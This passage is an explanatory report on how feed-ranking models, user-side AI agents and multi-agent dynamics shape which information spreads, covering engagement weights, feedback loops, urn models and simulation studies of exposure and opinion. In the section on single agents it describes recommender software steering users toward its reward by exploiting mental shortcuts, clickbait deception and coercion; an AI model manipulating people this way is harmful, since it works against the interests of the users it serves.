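# How interacting recommender systems and AI agents affect the wider information ecosystem

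## What these systems are and what makes an effect systemic

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for a particular user. Social platforms, streaming services, online shops and news apps all use recommender systems because each has far more items than anyone could look through. The ranking model is the part that scores the items and puts them in order.

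A recommender system operates among other agents. Creators (the people, organisations and AI agents that supply the items it recommends) watch what gets seen and adjust what they make. Automated accounts post and reply. Some people now let an AI agent, a system built on a language model that takes actions by itself, search and choose for them. All of these belong to an information ecosystem, which consists of the people, organisations, machines and channels through which a society produces, checks, spreads and uses information. Newsrooms, schools, libraries and encyclopedias are also part of it. Researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy have started to ask what happens to that ecosystem when many artificial agents act in it at once and respond to one another, even if each does its own task well.

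### How a platform builds a feed

A feed begins with a search for candidates. No platform can run its most expensive model over every post for every user, so a quicker search first cuts the field down. X, the platform that used to be Twitter, has published an outline of how its "For You" feed does this. One component collects posts from accounts the user follows, and another retrieves posts from the rest of the platform. Both lots then go to a single ranking model, a neural network based on the Grok language model, which estimates how likely this user is to react to each post in each of several ways. The system boils those estimates down to one number:

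score(u, i) = w₁·p₁(u, i) + w₂·p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the post. Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction (a like, a reply, a share), and each w is the weight the platform gives to that reaction. Signs of annoyance get a negative weight. The system sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

The platform's own priorities enter the ranking through the weights it gives to likes, replies and other responses. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes the formula Twitter published in 2023. In it, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75. Platforms change these weights often, and Twitter had already revised its file once when the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter Showed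 Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*. On 13 August 2026, X released the weights then in use. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"), reports that the code also contains bonuses for new authors, penalties for negative reactions and a mechanism to keep feeds varied.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the weights. It borrows the forty-to-one ratio from X; every other number is made up.

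| Post | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Copy link (weight 40) | "Not interested" (weight −50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's dog | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.24 |
| Angry political post | 5% | 6% | 0.4% | 1% | 0.31 |
| Guide to filing a tax return | 4% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.44 |

The tax guide scores 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.44, so it comes first. The dog comes last, although it is by far the post the user is most likely to like. If the weight on replies doubles to 20, the dog scores 0.34, the tax guide 0.49 and the angry post 0.91. The angry post moves to the top even though the user's tastes and the model's predictions have not changed.

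The system logs how the user reacts to the posts in the feed. Platforms call these reactions engagement, and their engineers train the next version of the ranking model on them. This creates a feedback loop, because the model's output affects its later training data. But the log covers only posts the system showed. If the model underrates gardening videos for some user, the system shows few of them, collects few reactions to them, and so has little evidence to correct the mistake.

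### One software agent, one user

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, treated this loop as an encounter between two parties. The software chooses something to show; the user reacts, which reveals something about the user and settles how well the software has done; the software learns, and the cycle starts again. In their notation, an agent facing situation sᵢ picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

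EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) · U(a, sⱼ),

where P is the probability that the action leads to outcome sⱼ and U is what that outcome is worth to the agent. The feed score has the same form. The predicted reactions play the part of P and the weights play the part of U. Designers fix U in advance, while the software keeps refining P from experience.

The software's reward depends on what the user does, so it gains by steering the user towards actions that increase that reward, whether or not they are good for the user. The encounter is cooperative when the interests of the two agree and partly competitive when they differ. Burr et al. distinguish several ways of steering, which include offering something the user does want, exploiting a mental shortcut (such as social pressure to share a story), deceiving with clickbait, and coercing, as when a user must sit through an advertisement first. A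 correctly predicted reaction is also not the same as a preference. According to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), X's ranking treats outrage as interest.

The two-party model is a deliberate simplification in which one person's behaviour is the software's whole environment. On a platform, what that person can see this evening depends on what creators posted this morning, which depended on what thousands of strangers clicked last week. A complete account of each pair of user and software would still miss these influences between pairs.

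### Three meanings of "multi-agent"

In a multi-agent recommender system, several interacting agents, at least some of them artificial, together determine what people see. The term covers three rather different kinds of system.

Engineers mostly mean a single recommender assembled from cooperating AI agents. In Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025), in *The Future is Agentic*, the running example is a customer who wants a Mickey Mouse birthday party with gluten-free food. One agent looks up the customer's history, others search for cakes and decorations, another checks that the collection hangs together, and another ranks the result. They define a multi-agent system as a triple (A, E, Π):

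- A is the set of agents, A₁ to Aₙ. Some may be language models and others simple rule-based programs.
- E is the environment they share, which in a shop means the catalogue, the customers' histories and their feedback.
- Π is the communication protocol. It consists of a table C, with a 1 wherever agent i may send messages to agent j and a 0 elsewhere, and a list Γ of permitted message types.

In the smallest case, a recommending agent sends a list of candidate items to an evaluating agent, which reports back any that break the shop's policy. A pilot study on Amazon shopping data compared a single call to a language model with several multi-agent pipelines, using the same customer histories and candidates for each. On representative samples, the single call offered the best balance of quality and cost, and the multi-agent pipelines helped mainly with customers whose histories were very varied.

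Seen from outside, a whole platform is also a multi-agent system, in which ranking models, creators, users and automated accounts all react to one another. The triple only partly fits, because there are agents and a shared environment, but no designer wrote the protocol. A creator can receive a kind of message that nobody sent, for example by noticing that short, angry videos do well this month.

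The remaining case is the user-side agent, which acts for a user and stands between that user and the platforms. It might read five news services and return a digest. Each service's ranking model then interacts with a program instead of a person, and the same software may interact with many services on behalf of many people.

Platforms as populations and user-side agents matter most for society. A company that builds a recommender from six agents can test the whole system before release and switch it off if it causes problems. No company has that control over all the creators, accounts, rival platforms and personal assistants its system interacts with. A recommender built from agents also affects society, but mainly as one participant among these many others.

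### Who has a stake

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, sort the parties affected by a recommendation into four groups.

*Users* are the people who receive recommendations, though one "user" in the data may be a family sharing an account. *Providers*, called creators in the definition above, supply the items, such as hotels on a booking site or musicians on a streaming service. Their livelihood can depend on exposure, the number or share of users who are shown an item. Milano and her co-authors use *system* to mean the platform's own interests, which can conflict with accuracy. For example, a dating site that finds a customer the perfect match is likely to lose that customer. The last group, *society*, includes people who have never opened the app. Recommending a hiking route too often can damage a wildlife reserve, and a recommender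 system that helps spread false claims about vaccines can lower the immunity of a whole population.

The groups overlap. On a dating site, users and providers are the same people, and a media company that recommends only its own productions is both provider and platform. Society usually includes the members of all the other groups, so a harm to society can affect people who were satisfied as users.

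One of their shopping examples shows this most clearly. Each customer prefers the cheaper product and gives little thought to its packaging or how far it has travelled. A system that predicts those preferences well will serve each customer well, but its combined recommendations may still have an environmental effect that the same customers would reject as citizens. Economists call a cost that falls outside the transaction an externality. Recommender systems usually have no place to record externalities because, as Milano and colleagues point out, they normally represent users and items, and less often anyone else. In the scoring formula above, every p concerns one user's reaction to one post. A platform could add a term for effects on third parties, but it would first need some way to estimate them.

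### What makes an effect systemic

A systemic effect is a change in the information ecosystem that arises from many interactions together and that nobody could identify by examining any one of them. An effect can be widespread without being systemic. For example, a faulty update might make a ranking model drop every post in Welsh, but an engineer could trace all the damage to one component.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a small example of a systemic effect. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. To illustrate with invented figures, one program might set its price at 0.99 times its rival's, to be cheaper, while the other charges 1.25 times its rival's. Either rule sets a sensible, stable price against a competitor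 whose price is fixed, so testing each program that way would find nothing wrong. When the two programs react to each other, every round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375, and a $50 book passes $24 million in the 62nd round.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS research institute in Berlin, uses a stricter test for what it calls emergent behaviour, which must be impossible to deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. That seems too strict here because it would exclude the $24 million textbook, whose price anyone who knew both pricing rules could have predicted. The weaker test, that no single part reveals the effect on its own, includes such cases and allows that they might be predicted by studying the parts together. The study's definition of a *systemic risk* is easier to accept. It is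 the risk of an event that badly impairs a system made of people and technology, or that seriously damages social values, assets or goods. This definition covers only harm, whereas a systemic effect can also be beneficial.

Averages are a poor guide to systemic effects. Suppose a thousand users each read ten news articles a week, then the platform changes its ranking, and half of them now read eighteen while the other half read two. The average is still ten, so a dashboard that tracks the average shows no change, even though five hundred people read a fifth as much news as before and the two halves have much less in common to talk about.

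Conversely, changes too small for anyone to mind can add up to a large effect. Suppose a million people in a region each see twenty posts a day, two of them from local newspapers, and a new ranking model replaces one of those two with a national story. The other nineteen posts stay the same, so hardly anybody notices, and some people prefer the new feed. But the local papers' daily views fall from two million to one million. If the papers need 1.4 million to cover their costs, they close, and then nobody reports on the town council, even for readers who don't use the platform. An experiment that switched one user to the new model and compared that user's satisfaction before and after would have found no harm, because switching one user causes none. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that an AI system in a network can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

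The newspaper example also involves two timescales. Reading habits can shift within weeks or months of a change in ranking, which is what "medium term" means here for behaviour. Institutions and stores of knowledge, such as newspapers, scientific literatures, encyclopedias and the text that future AI models will learn from, take years to shrink or fill with errors, and that is the long term. Darius and colleagues similarly distinguish systemic risks that strike suddenly, like a blackout in a power grid run by AI agents, from those that do gradual damage. Their main example of gradual damage is social media, where they claim that media, ranking algorithms and opinion dynamics together cause steadily rising polarization. They cite only one source for this, and a causal claim about whole societies needs much more evidence.

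### Where interaction goes wrong

Hammond and colleagues name seven features of multi-agent settings that make failures more likely, though they caution that the list is incomplete and that some features overlap. Four of the seven are directly relevant to recommendation.

*Network effects* are consequences of how the members of a network are connected, beyond what each member is like. In a small experiment in their report, they took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had the language model GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. Then GPT-3.5, an older model, repeatedly rewrote every article in different styles, such as for teenagers or as comedy, and answered the questions after each round. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of between four and five percentage points per rewrite. A single rewrite might pass an editor's check,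 but a chain of them can make the article unreliable. Because GPT-3.5 also answered the questions, some of the loss may come from poor reading, and newer models probably lose less at each step. Small losses would still compound wherever programs paraphrase one another's paraphrases. Apparently separate agents can also be connected by running on the same few underlying models, which makes them liable to make the same mistake at the same time.

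*Selection pressures* determine which behaviours last, even if no one intends the result. For an AI agent, the most obvious pressure is training, but developers and users also select agents by keeping those that perform well and dropping the others. On a platform, exposure selects among posts and creators in a similar way. Styles that score well earn attention and are copied, while styles that score badly disappear, along with the people who cannot afford to continue with them.

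*Destabilising dynamics* arise when systems that adapt to one another enter runaway feedback, go round in cycles or shift suddenly from one state to another. The textbook on Amazon is a small example. A much larger one is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar problem with recommendations, in which a person gets news from one AI agent and social posts from another. Each agent adapts to the person's tastes and also shifts them a little. Each therefore learns from preferences that the other has already changed, and both settle on a narrow range faster than either would alone. The reasoning is coherent, but this is a thought experiment, and the strength of the effect in practice depends on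 how much recommendations change people's tastes.

*Information asymmetries* exist when one party to an interaction knows relevant things that another doesn't, as with the seller and buyer of a used car. Feeds have many of them. The platform knows its weights and which experiments it is running. The creator knows whether a story is true and whether the account posting it is automated. The reader may know none of this. X's release of its weights narrows one of these gaps for researchers, but also for anyone who wants to game the ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute had raised that danger about the 2023 release.

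Hammond and colleagues wrote mainly about advanced AI agents, and judged in 2025 that most of the risks they listed had not yet appeared. Recommender systems are older and simpler than those agents, and their feedback loops have operated among real users for years.

Darius and colleagues build on that report and concentrate on consequences for society. Their most useful contribution here is a classification of systems by feedback, adapted from Fromm. In some systems, such as a clock, the parts produce the whole without any feedback from it. In others, the state of the whole affects the parts. If that feedback both reinforces and damps changes, the system can settle; if it does only one, the system is likely to become unstable. Their example is a language model trained on web text. Quality can hold while people correct the errors that models put on the web, but errors accumulate when crawlers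 feed uncorrected text into the next round of training. A third class of systems has many feedback loops at once. They place X in this class because of its rival opinion groups, the exchanges within and between them, the platform's recommendation functions and its owner's political influence. The scheme suggests asking where the damping in any feed comes from. A "not interested" button is one source, though a weak one if few people press it.

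They also list seventeen risks in seven groups, several of which apply readily to recommender systems. Early mistakes can spread and become entrenched, as when a new creator's first video does badly by chance and the system stops showing the next ones. Agents can adapt rationally to a pattern and strengthen it by doing so, like the creator who dislikes angry videos but makes them anyway. Some participants may come to distrust the rest and leave, which undermines the system's legitimacy. These "exit risks" are among the additions to Hammond and colleagues' work. The list is limited as evidence because it comes from a reading of the literature and two imagined scenarios, one about electricity grids and one about welfare offices, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of the risks is.

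There is firmer support for one entry, which is that a system made entirely of safe agents can be unsafe. This can happen because the agents interact in a way nobody anticipated, or because one of them behaves unexpectedly along a known connection. Darius and colleagues cite experiments by Erisken and co-workers in which no simple weighted sum of individual language models' results could predict how the models behaved in groups.

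## How ranking decides which information spreads

When a platform ranks posts by the reactions they receive, small early differences can grow into large ones. Suppose two people post equally good photographs of an eclipse in the same minute. By luck, three of the first ten people who see photograph A click on it, compared with one of the first ten who see photograph B. The system then ranks A higher, so more people see it. Even if viewers like both photographs equally, A gets more clicks, which raise its ranking further.

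That loop can finish in a few hours, but the feedback loop through the training data is slower. If the next ranking model learns from A's many clicks that posts from its photographer do well, that photographer's next post starts with an advantage.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as a name for the mutual influence between users and software. The paper acknowledges that people have always taken recommendations from librarians, friends and advertisers. Recommender systems differ because they are present on every platform, have data on each person's habits, adapt quickly, and record both the suggestion and the response. The data available to outside researchers usually show what people chose, but not what the platform had recommended beforehand or how often it retrained its model. Most studies of the whole feedback loop between users and recommender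 systems are therefore simulations.

### An urn with two posts

The simplest model of the loop is the Pólya urn from probability theory. In it, two equally good posts, A and B, start with one click each. If A has *a* clicks and B has *b*, the next click goes to A with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The first new click is equally likely to go to A or B. If A gets it, A has two clicks out of three, so the next one goes to A with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both of the first two new clicks is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B has the same chance, which leaves 1/3 for an even split. (If each click were decided by a fair coin, an even split would happen half the time.) After 100 new clicks, A is equally likely to have gained any number from 0 to 100. A's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. In one run out of five, one of these two equally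 good posts finishes with more than 90% of the clicks.

Early clicks matter most. The post that gets the first new click finishes ahead three times out of four, while the thousandth click changes each post's share of clicks by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

Ranking may also reward popularity more or less than proportionally. To allow for this, mathematicians raise the counts to a power α, so that the next click goes to A with probability a^α/(a^α + b^α). *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* sets out the three possible outcomes:

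- If α is below 1, the shares even out.
- If α is exactly 1, they settle at random, as above.
- If α is above 1, one post eventually gets every click, and the other gets only a finite number however long the process runs.

With α = 2, for example, a post that gets the first click has odds of 4 to 1 of getting the next, then 9 to 1 and 16 to 1 if it keeps getting clicks. In about 54% of runs, the post that gets the first click gets all the others. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) shows that when the feedback is close to proportional, the change to monopoly passes through intermediate, hierarchical states.

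Real platforms may collect many clicks before they update a ranking. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) represents this by adding clicks in independent batches. Every post then keeps a non-negligible share if its chance of a click is proportional to its existing clicks, but if the chance is proportional to those clicks raised to a power α above 1, one post still takes all but a negligible fraction. Slower updating alone would therefore not prevent one post from taking nearly all the clicks.

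A sorted list tends to widen small leads, because people click more on whatever is near the top. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates measured click rates with a curve on which the item in place n attracts clicks in proportion to n^−0.8. On that curve, second place gets 57% as many clicks as first place, and tenth place gets 16%. Suppose A leads B by 51 clicks to 49. If their next clicks were split in proportion to their past ones, A would get 51%, but at the top of a list of two it gets 64%. A post ranked too low to appear in anyone's feed gets no clicks.

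Popularity influences what people choose. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) describes an experiment by Salganik and co-workers in which participants could listen to songs, see how popular they were and decide whether to download them. The gap between successful and unsuccessful songs widened.

### One ranking rule on four kinds of platform

The urn model has no social network, and everyone can see both posts. On real platforms, who can see what depends on follows, friendships and communities, and each platform combines its own structure with its own ranking. That makes it hard to tell from real data whether the structure or the ranking causes an effect. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, using an agent-based simulation, in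 which many simulated users each follow simple rules.

The simulation used four platform structures. On the TikTok-like platform, anyone's post can reach anyone. The Twitter-like one uses a sample of a real follower network, the Facebook-like one combines friends, groups and pages, and on the Reddit-like one posts stay inside 100 communities. Each structure was tested with two ranking algorithms, one that puts the newest post first and one that puts the most reshared post first. Each of the eight combinations ran ten times with different random seeds, with 10,000 agents and 10,000 steps per run.

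At each step the program activates one agent at random. The agent writes a post with probability 0.45. If it doesn't, it may view a feed of ten posts and reshare one whose quality exceeds its personal threshold. It also likes a post. Each post has a random quality between −1 (misleading) and +1 (informative), with every value equally likely, so the average is zero. The last two columns below show the average quality of what agents saw, counting a post once for each agent who saw it.

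| Platform type | Posts anyone saw, newest first | Posts anyone saw, most reshared first | Quality seen, newest first | Quality seen, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 8.8% | 5.0% | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 16.9% | 0.2% | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Popularity ranking made no detectable difference on the Reddit-like platform. On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms, it concentrated attention on fewer posts, but those posts were of slightly higher quality. Saeed and colleagues attribute the improvement to posts there spreading through chains of people who each reshare only what meets their standard, so that popular posts have already been filtered.

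Quality fell sharply on the TikTok-like platform. The posts that spread most widely were nearly all among the earliest in each run. They filled every agent's ten-post feed, collected reshares and kept later posts out. Each run produced about 4,464 posts, and 0.2% of that is roughly nine, close to the number of slots in a feed. Among posts that at least one agent saw, a typical post reached about ten agents under the newest-first rule and about 4,560 under popularity ranking.

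Popularity ranking had stopped selecting for quality, so the winners were random rather than uniformly bad. Average quality in the ten runs ranged from −0.243 to +0.439, whereas under the newest-first rule the runs differed by only 0.083. Picking nine posts at random for each run would be expected to give about the same spread as popularity ranking and an average of zero, very near the observed 0.032. If this happens on real platforms, removing a bad post that has won early would only make room for another post chosen by luck.

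Some of the model's simplifications directly affect its results. Its popularity rule ignores a post's age, so a post that becomes popular early never loses rank as it gets older. Neither algorithm is personalised, unlike TikTok's real one. Agents' standards never change, and there are no moderators. The simulation has as many steps as agents, so the average agent acts only once, and the model leaves out people who return day after day. The null result for Reddit looks especially fragile because the ranking rule may have had very little to rank. That network had only 2,000 links between users and communities, so at least 8,000 of the 10,000 users belonged to none, and no post reached more than seven agents.

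Saeed and colleagues found that the same ranking rule can be harmless on one platform structure but severely reduce quality on another. Their results don't quite support their conclusion that a platform's structure matters more than its algorithm. When the newest posts came first, changing the structure moved quality by no more than 0.06, while changing the algorithm on the TikTok-like platform moved it by 0.35.

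### Whose posts people see

Simulating posts that don't differ in quality shows what a ranking rule does on its own. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) reports such a simulation, run on YSocial, a simulator of platforms such as X and Bluesky. For 60 simulated days, 1,000 agents wrote posts and reacted to ten-post feeds. They chose what to react to at random, so no post deserved more attention than another. Posts expired after 72 hours, which removes one weakness of the previous model.

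The study compared seven ranking rules. Two were versions of collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked. Their results were almost identical, so the table leaves one of them out. The results shown are for a network with a few very well-connected accounts. The Gini coefficient in the last column measures how unequally exposure is divided among creators, from 0 when all get the same amount to nearly 1 when a few get almost all of it.

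| Ranking rule | Recent posts shown to anyone | Creators shown to anyone | Inequality among creators (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 38% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Most reactions first | 2% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Collaborative filtering | 99.7% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Mostly followed accounts, newest first | 93% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Mostly followed accounts, most reactions first | 74% | 100% | 0.72 |
| Mixed signals | 98% | 100% | 0.42 |

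Under pure popularity ranking, half the creators were invisible, although their posts were no worse than those of other creators. Once a post was ten hours old, the reactions it had received predicted its later exposure almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

When most of the feed came from followed accounts, far more posts reached users, because each post competed mainly within its own neighbourhood of the network. Inequality among creators barely fell, but different creators benefited. Under pure popularity ranking anyone could benefit, whereas here it was those who already had the most connections. These creators each received about 10,000 more recommendations than they did when the same kind of feed put the newest posts first. A follower network can therefore keep many posts in circulation and still favour established accounts, which qualifies the reassuring result for the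 Twitter-like platform above.

The excellent score for collaborative filtering should be treated with some caution. Morini and colleagues point out that earlier studies found it favoured popular items. A system that looks for shared tastes picks up the popular items that many people have in common in real histories, but random reactions contain no such pattern.

### How retraining makes people more alike

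The slower loop, through the training data, can make people's choices more alike even when each person gets a personal feed. Suppose Ana prefers folk music and Ben prefers metal. The system shows both of them this week's hit, and both play it. Their records now overlap, and nothing in the log shows that the recommendation caused the overlap. The next model treats their tastes as similar and recommends to each some of what the other has played. If they play it, their records overlap more.

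Chaney and colleagues tested this in simulated communities of 100 users. Each user chose one item per round, based partly on personal taste and partly on the order of the list. The researchers compared systems trained once with systems retrained every round. They measured how similar two users' choices were with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both users chose by the number that at least one of them chose.

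Some overlap is desirable because people share tastes, so the researchers compared each system with an ideal recommender that knew exactly how much each user would enjoy each item. Systems trained once made users slightly more alike than the ideal did, but the excess faded. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal did, and the excess kept growing without making them any better off. Users who benefited least tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of their nearest neighbour, so people with unusual tastes may be harmed most.

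The study predates today's recommenders, and its users never chose an item twice. Its diagnosis is still useful because it suggests a remedy, giving less weight to clicks the system itself caused. In a preliminary test, this weighting made users better off and less alike. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a parallel from policing, which Ensign and colleagues studied with an urn model. Software sends officers to the district with the most recorded crime, the officers record more crime because they are there, and the software sends them back. The correction in that model also gives less weight to crime that officers found because the software sent them there.

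### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

A population's choices can become less varied overall even as individuals' choices become more varied. For example, four listeners might each play only their favourite artist, a different one for each listener, ten times a week. A recommender system then introduces the other three to the first listener's favourite, and they give that artist half their plays. Those three now hear two artists instead of one, but the first listener's favourite has gone from 25% of all plays to 62.5%.

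Anwar and colleagues offer definitions that make this precise. They place every item on a numerical scale of genre and have every user consume the same number of items. Variety *within* users is the average, over all users, of the variance in what each one consumes. Variety *between* users is the variance of the users' personal averages. With equal consumption, a standard identity links the two:

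total variety = variety within users + variety between users

If variety within users rises from 1 to 2 while variety between users falls from 6 to 3, total variety falls from 7 to 5. In simulations, recommendations based on past behaviour reduced the variety between users by steering everyone towards blockbusters, but had little effect on the variety within users.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated two years of shopping, starting from the real purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers and retraining the recommender every month. They varied how often customers chose from the recommended list, from never to always. As customers relied on it more, their individual purchases became more evenly spread, by 11% to 35% on the Gini measure, but for most recommenders, purchases across the whole population became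 more concentrated.

The effect depended heavily on the model. LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, more than doubled the similarity between customers. NeuMF reduced similarity by a third and left overall concentration roughly unchanged. NeuMF was also the most accurate recommender tested, so good predictions don't necessarily require more concentration.

They note that a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer had found the same combination of effects. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a paper about podcasts on Spotify, describes that experiment's effect on the variety of each person's choices as neutral to positive, and cites other work in which personalisation narrowed individual choices.

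*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, added listening data from the music service Last.fm and tracked the simulated users month by month instead of comparing them only at the end. Users who followed recommendations more generally had more varied consumption than those who followed them less, clearly on Last.fm and only mildly on Amazon. But everyone's consumption narrowed over the two years. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual variety is an illusion produced by looking at a single moment.

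The results do not fully support that conclusion. Consumption narrowed at every tested level of reliance on the recommender, including zero, so something other than recommendations must explain at least part of the decline. One candidate is the rule for unaided choice, which draws 40% of the options from items the person has already bought or played. A safer reading is that recommendations raised the level of individual variety in this model but did not stop its decline. The measure of variety can also mislead. On Last.fm, one recommender appeared to broaden people's listening but had only spread their plays more evenly over music they already knew.

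### Recommenders that generate their suggestions

All these simulations use recommenders that score items one by one. Some newer systems, called generative recommenders, describe every item by a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine. They recommend an item by generating one code after another, much as a language model generates text. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these systems, TIGER and OneRec, with two traditional models, SASRec and Mamba4Rec. The comparison used a closed-loop simulation, in which users' reactions to recommendations change later ones. A language model simulated about 4,900 users shopping for office products and 19,400 shopping for toys. In each of 15 cycles, every user picked one of five recommended items, and the researchers then retrained the recommender.

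The generative models, OneRec and TIGER, kept users' lists more distinct from one another. After the last cycle on office products, the average overlap between two users' lists was 0.064 for OneRec and 0.108 for TIGER, compared with 0.138 for Mamba4Rec and 0.223 for SASRec. The generative models also generally preserved a wider range of product categories for each user.

Exposure still became more concentrated with all four models. On toys, SASRec's Gini coefficient rose from 0.598 to 0.907. OneRec's was already high and rose only from 0.903 to 0.916, while Mamba4Rec's ended lowest of the four, at 0.760. Yang and colleagues ran each set-up once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also did not check their simulated shoppers against real ones.

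For TIGER on office products, the narrowing was greatest in the coarsest codes, whose variety, measured by entropy, fell by 54%, compared with 13% for the finest codes. The ten most common coarse codes accounted for 27% of recommendations at the start and 87% by the end. The model kept recommending different items, but from fewer and fewer parts of the catalogue. Larger models' recommendations narrowed less, at least on toys. After 15 cycles, a 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec still used 129 of the 256 coarse codes, while a half-billion-parameter version used 63.

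## How recommendations shift opinion across a population

Simulations of ranking usually hold people's tastes fixed and track which posts reach them. Models of opinion dynamics also let people's views change. A typical model represents each person's view on one question as a number, with one rule for who hears from whom and another for how hearing someone changes that number. Researchers add a recommender system by changing the first rule.

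### Filter bubbles and echo chambers as hypotheses

A filter bubble forms when software keeps choosing information a person already agrees with, narrowing what they see. An echo chamber is a group of like-minded people who hear mostly from one another. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, connect the two in what they call the personalization-polarization hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, personalisation gives people more contact with views like their own, which hardens their opinions and causes the population to drift into opposed camps.

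There is evidence for the separate steps by which personalisation is predicted to polarise opinion. People seek out others like themselves, Facebook's personalisation adds to that tendency, and conversation among like-minded people tends to strengthen what they already think. But people read much of their online news on sites that don't personalise it, and one analysis of Twitter suggested that most users still saw varied content, which made them more moderate. Keijzer and Mäs think the question remains unsettled. Because millions of users also influence one another, steps that hold for individuals may not add up to polarisation across a population.

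Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) point out in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* that studies of echo chambers have not separated hostile contacts from friendly ones, so two camps that constantly trade insults can look well connected. Models of opinion similarly measure how far apart views are but leave out affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

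### When two people meet

In the bounded-confidence model, each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and people meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by no more than a threshold, ε, both move to the midpoint; otherwise, neither changes. For example, people at 0.5 and 0.75 both move to 0.625 if ε is 0.3, but stay where they are if ε is 0.2. After many meetings, the population settles into clusters that no longer influence one another. The number of large clusters is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down, so the population reaches consensus when ε is large and splits into more clusters as ε shrinks.

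Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, added a recommender by changing who meets whom. Once the model has picked person i, it picks person j with probability

p(j) = d(i, j)^−γ / Σₖ d(i, k)^−γ,

where d is the distance between two opinions and γ is the strength of the bias. At γ = 0 everyone is equally likely to be picked, as in the original model. A larger γ favours people who already agree.

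A person at 0.5 could meet someone at 0.55 or someone at 0.75. The distances are 0.05 and 0.25, so the nearer person is 5^γ times as likely to be chosen. The last column assumes that ε is large enough for either meeting to have an effect.

| Strength of bias (γ) | Chance of meeting 0.55 | Chance of meeting 0.75 | Average change in the person's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.075 |
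| 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 25/26 | 1/26 | 0.029 |

Sîrbu and colleagues ran the model with 500 people, 100 times for each setting. With ε = 0.35, the population reached consensus without bias, but extra clusters began to appear at γ = 1.3. With ε = 0.32, the population formed nearly two clusters on average at γ = 1.6. A population with ε = 0.2, which splits in two without bias, moved towards three clusters. Above ε = 0.4, every population they tested still ended in one cluster. Populations split more easily when they were small or started with a gap in the middle of the opinion range.

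Opinions also took far longer to settle. At ε = 0.4, the number of meetings needed grew roughly like exp(γ^3.4), so raising γ from 1 to 1.5 multiplies it by about twenty. When people meet only others with similar opinions, each meeting changes their opinions very little, as the last column of the table shows. A population that would eventually agree may therefore still be divided at the time of an election.

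The polarization in these results is relative to the same population without the bias. Sîrbu and colleagues show that in this model, every meeting that changes anyone's mind reduces the total distance between people's opinions. The population therefore always finishes closer together than it began, and a recommender can preserve existing disagreement but not add to it.

### Recommending whom to follow

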